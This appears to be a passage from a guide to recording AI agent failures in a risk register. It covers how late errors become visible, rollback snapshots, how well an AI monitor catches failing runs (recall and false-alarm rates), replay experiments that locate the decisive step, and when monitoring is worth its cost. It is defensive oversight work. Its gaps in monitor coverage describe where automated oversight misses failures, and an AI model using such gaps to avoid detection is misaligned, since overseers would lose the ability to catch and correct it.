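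These step numbers could be misleading in a register. The seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail later or in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that crashed or ended abnormally, which are the easiest failures to notice, so the typical delay across all failures is probably shorter. "No return" means only that they never saw the agent recover; recovery may still have been possible.

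### What the delay means for an entry

The detection field should state what the signal is and how long after the error it appears. If the delay is ten steps and the agent sends an email at each step, ten people will have received a wrong email before anyone could know, and the blast radius has to include them.

The delay also affects the rollback field. Suppose a harness keeps snapshots of the last five steps, and an error at step 7 produces no visible sign until step 16. The oldest snapshot is then from step 12, so every snapshot contains the error. Keeping one snapshot from each successful check, however old, would be safer than keeping a fixed number of recent ones.

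A run usually can't be saved by the time the alert arrives, so the default response should be to stop the agent and restart it from an earlier state instead of asking it to repair the damage. Agents are poor at such repairs. In 24% of failed runs, they spent most of the remaining steps fixing the wrong problem, and this accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after failure became unavoidable.

A team can detect failures earlier by checking the agent's assumptions before it acts on them. False premises, such as the belief that a command had worked, caused 31% of the decisive errors. In the website example, the harness could have caught the error within a few steps by confirming that the working folder was a repository before allowing the first edit. The length of a repair attempt is also a useful signal. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones took 12, so a harness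 could reasonably request help after about ten, though this would interrupt some repairs that were about to succeed.

### A monitor that reads the run as it happens

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures in real time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. The test used 2,659 partial runs taken from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

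The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. Its median advance warning before the point of no return was zero, and it flagged fewer than one failure in ten beforehand.

Giving the monitor the task requirements helped most with failures that look normal from the outside. Recall for ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, because a monitor can't detect a skipped instruction that it was never given. Recall for failures caused by the environment, such as a blocked download, barely changed (38% to 42%), since the agent's behaviour already revealed them. Providing the full task description is an easy improvement, but even then this monitor isn't reliable enough to be a register's only detection signal for any failure that matters.

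### Finding the step that caused the failure

After an alarm, many teams ask a language model to work out where the run went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definition of failure.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to check such answers by experiment. They took failed attempts to fix real software bugs, restored the exact state of the system after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. If the agent succeeds in 60% of continuations after step 8 but only 10% after step 9, then what it did in step 9 removed most of its chance of success, whether or not that step looks like a mistake.

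They did this for 47 failed runs of one agent, with an average of 331 continuations per run, and then asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. Of the 95 distinct blamed steps that the experiment tested directly, 64 made no difference to the agent's chance of success. The newest models also wrongly reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs by this agent, and in all ten by a second agent.

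A human annotator with a background in software engineering did little better at finding the decisive step. The annotator read 30 of the failed runs without knowing the outcome and identified the step in two. The annotator was much less likely to find fault with a successful run, doing so in one of ten.

These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The models had to name the first mistake, which isn't necessarily the step that did the most damage, so a model could correctly name a mistake that the agent would usually have recovered from. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contain at least one error, so some of the blame counted as false may have been accurate too. The experiment itself is also uncertain, because Shen and colleagues confirmed both ends of the decisive drop with at least 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs.

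Still, a team usually wants to know which step caused a failure so it can decide where to restart, and the models' labels didn't help with that. In an offline calculation, restarting at the point the experiment identified raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a model had labelled as the cause lowered it slightly. A rollback field should therefore name a restore point that passed a deterministic check, not one that a model picks after reading the log.

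The experiment costs far too much to run during an incident, but it could be worth the money after a serious one if the team can replay the run exactly. Shen and colleagues exactly replayed 74% of the runs they tried.

Their result also casts some doubt on the median of step 7 for the decisive error, because people labelled that error by reading the runs. The annotators agreed well (κ between 0.78 and 0.94), but they started from the same machine-written draft and could have agreed on the wrong step. The first visible sign is more reliable because it is an event in the log.

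### False alarms when failures are rare

A detector that looks good in a study can be nearly unusable in practice, because agents in a study fail much more often. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the good runs. In 100 runs:

- one run fails, and the detector catches it 90% of the time, for 0.9 real alarms;
- 99 runs succeed, and the detector flags 5% of them, for 4.95 false alarms.

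That makes about 5.9 alarms per 100 runs, of which 0.9 are real. An engineer who answers an alarm will find nothing wrong about 85% of the time. With the same detector, that percentage would be very different at other failure rates.

| Share of runs that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
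| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The alarms from Zhao and colleagues' monitor were correct 82% of the time, but half of the runs in that test had failed. The monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of early extracts from successful runs. If 1% of runs failed, and the monitor checked each run once with the same error rates, 1,000 runs would produce about three real alarms and 25 false ones. Checking each run repeatedly would probably catch more failures, but it would also create more chances for false alarms.

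Raising the catch rate does little to increase the share of alarms that are real. If the detector in the table caught every failure, 17% of its alarms would be real at a 1% failure rate, up from 15%. If it still caught 90% of failures but flagged 0.5% of good runs instead of 5%, the share would rise to 65%. A team choosing between two detectors should therefore compare their false-alarm rates first, unless a single missed failure would be disastrous.

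A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, it reduces false alarms from 4.95 to 0.25 and real ones from 0.9 to 0.81, so about three-quarters of the remaining alarms are real. Two prompts to the same model are unlikely to have unrelated errors, so rerunning the software's tests after the first alarm would be a better second check.

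The number of alarms matters as well as the proportion that are real. A loop that starts every five minutes runs 288 times a day. At these rates, it would set off about 17 alarms a day, of which two or three would be real. Greyling lists the notification fatigue that tends to follow as a separate failure mode.

### How much detection an agent needs

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, sets out when such monitoring is worth the effort. Its contributors come from universities, AI companies and civil society organisations. The report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or calls a person. It argues that the need for this monitoring depends on three things.

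Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for an agent that reads financial records or changes critical code, and low for one that summarises documents. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed sequence.

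Partnership on AI wants riskier agents to have failure detection before an action, while it runs, and across a series of steps. Checking across steps is meant to catch failures such as session context contamination, where each step looks harmless on its own. Microsoft similarly says human approval should get stricter as actions become harder to reverse and their blast radius grows.

The examples are illustrations, so a team shouldn't copy them straight into a register. Partnership on AI lists deleting data as irreversible and actions through outside companies' APIs as conditionally reversible. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, deleting a volume at Railway could fall into either category, depending on whether it was done through the dashboard or the API.

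Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can roughly double the cost of running an agent, which is already high. Poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm the people who receive the alerts or miss critical failures. Partnership on AI leaves open whether companies will have enough commercial or regulatory reason to pay for monitoring.

Whether monitoring is worth the money depends on how much harm a failure could do. In a rough example, an agent and its monitor each cost $2 a run, and each alarm takes $10 of an engineer's time. With the detector described above and a 1% failure rate, monitoring 100 runs costs $200, handling the alarms costs about $59, and the detector catches 0.9 failures, so each failure caught costs nearly $290. That would be too much for an agent that summarises documents, where a mistake might waste ten minutes of someone's time. It would be well worth paying for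 an agent that could send $5,000 to the wrong account, but only if the alarm comes before the payment leaves, because a later alarm costs the same and may not help recover any of the money.

Pan and colleagues suggest matching the response to the risk, starting with extra logging and moving up to a pause, a request for human confirmation, a blocked action and finally isolation of the system. Graded responses make a weak detector more useful. If only 15% of alarms are real, waking an engineer for each one is a bad policy, but saving a snapshot and holding the agent's next irreversible action until morning may be acceptable.
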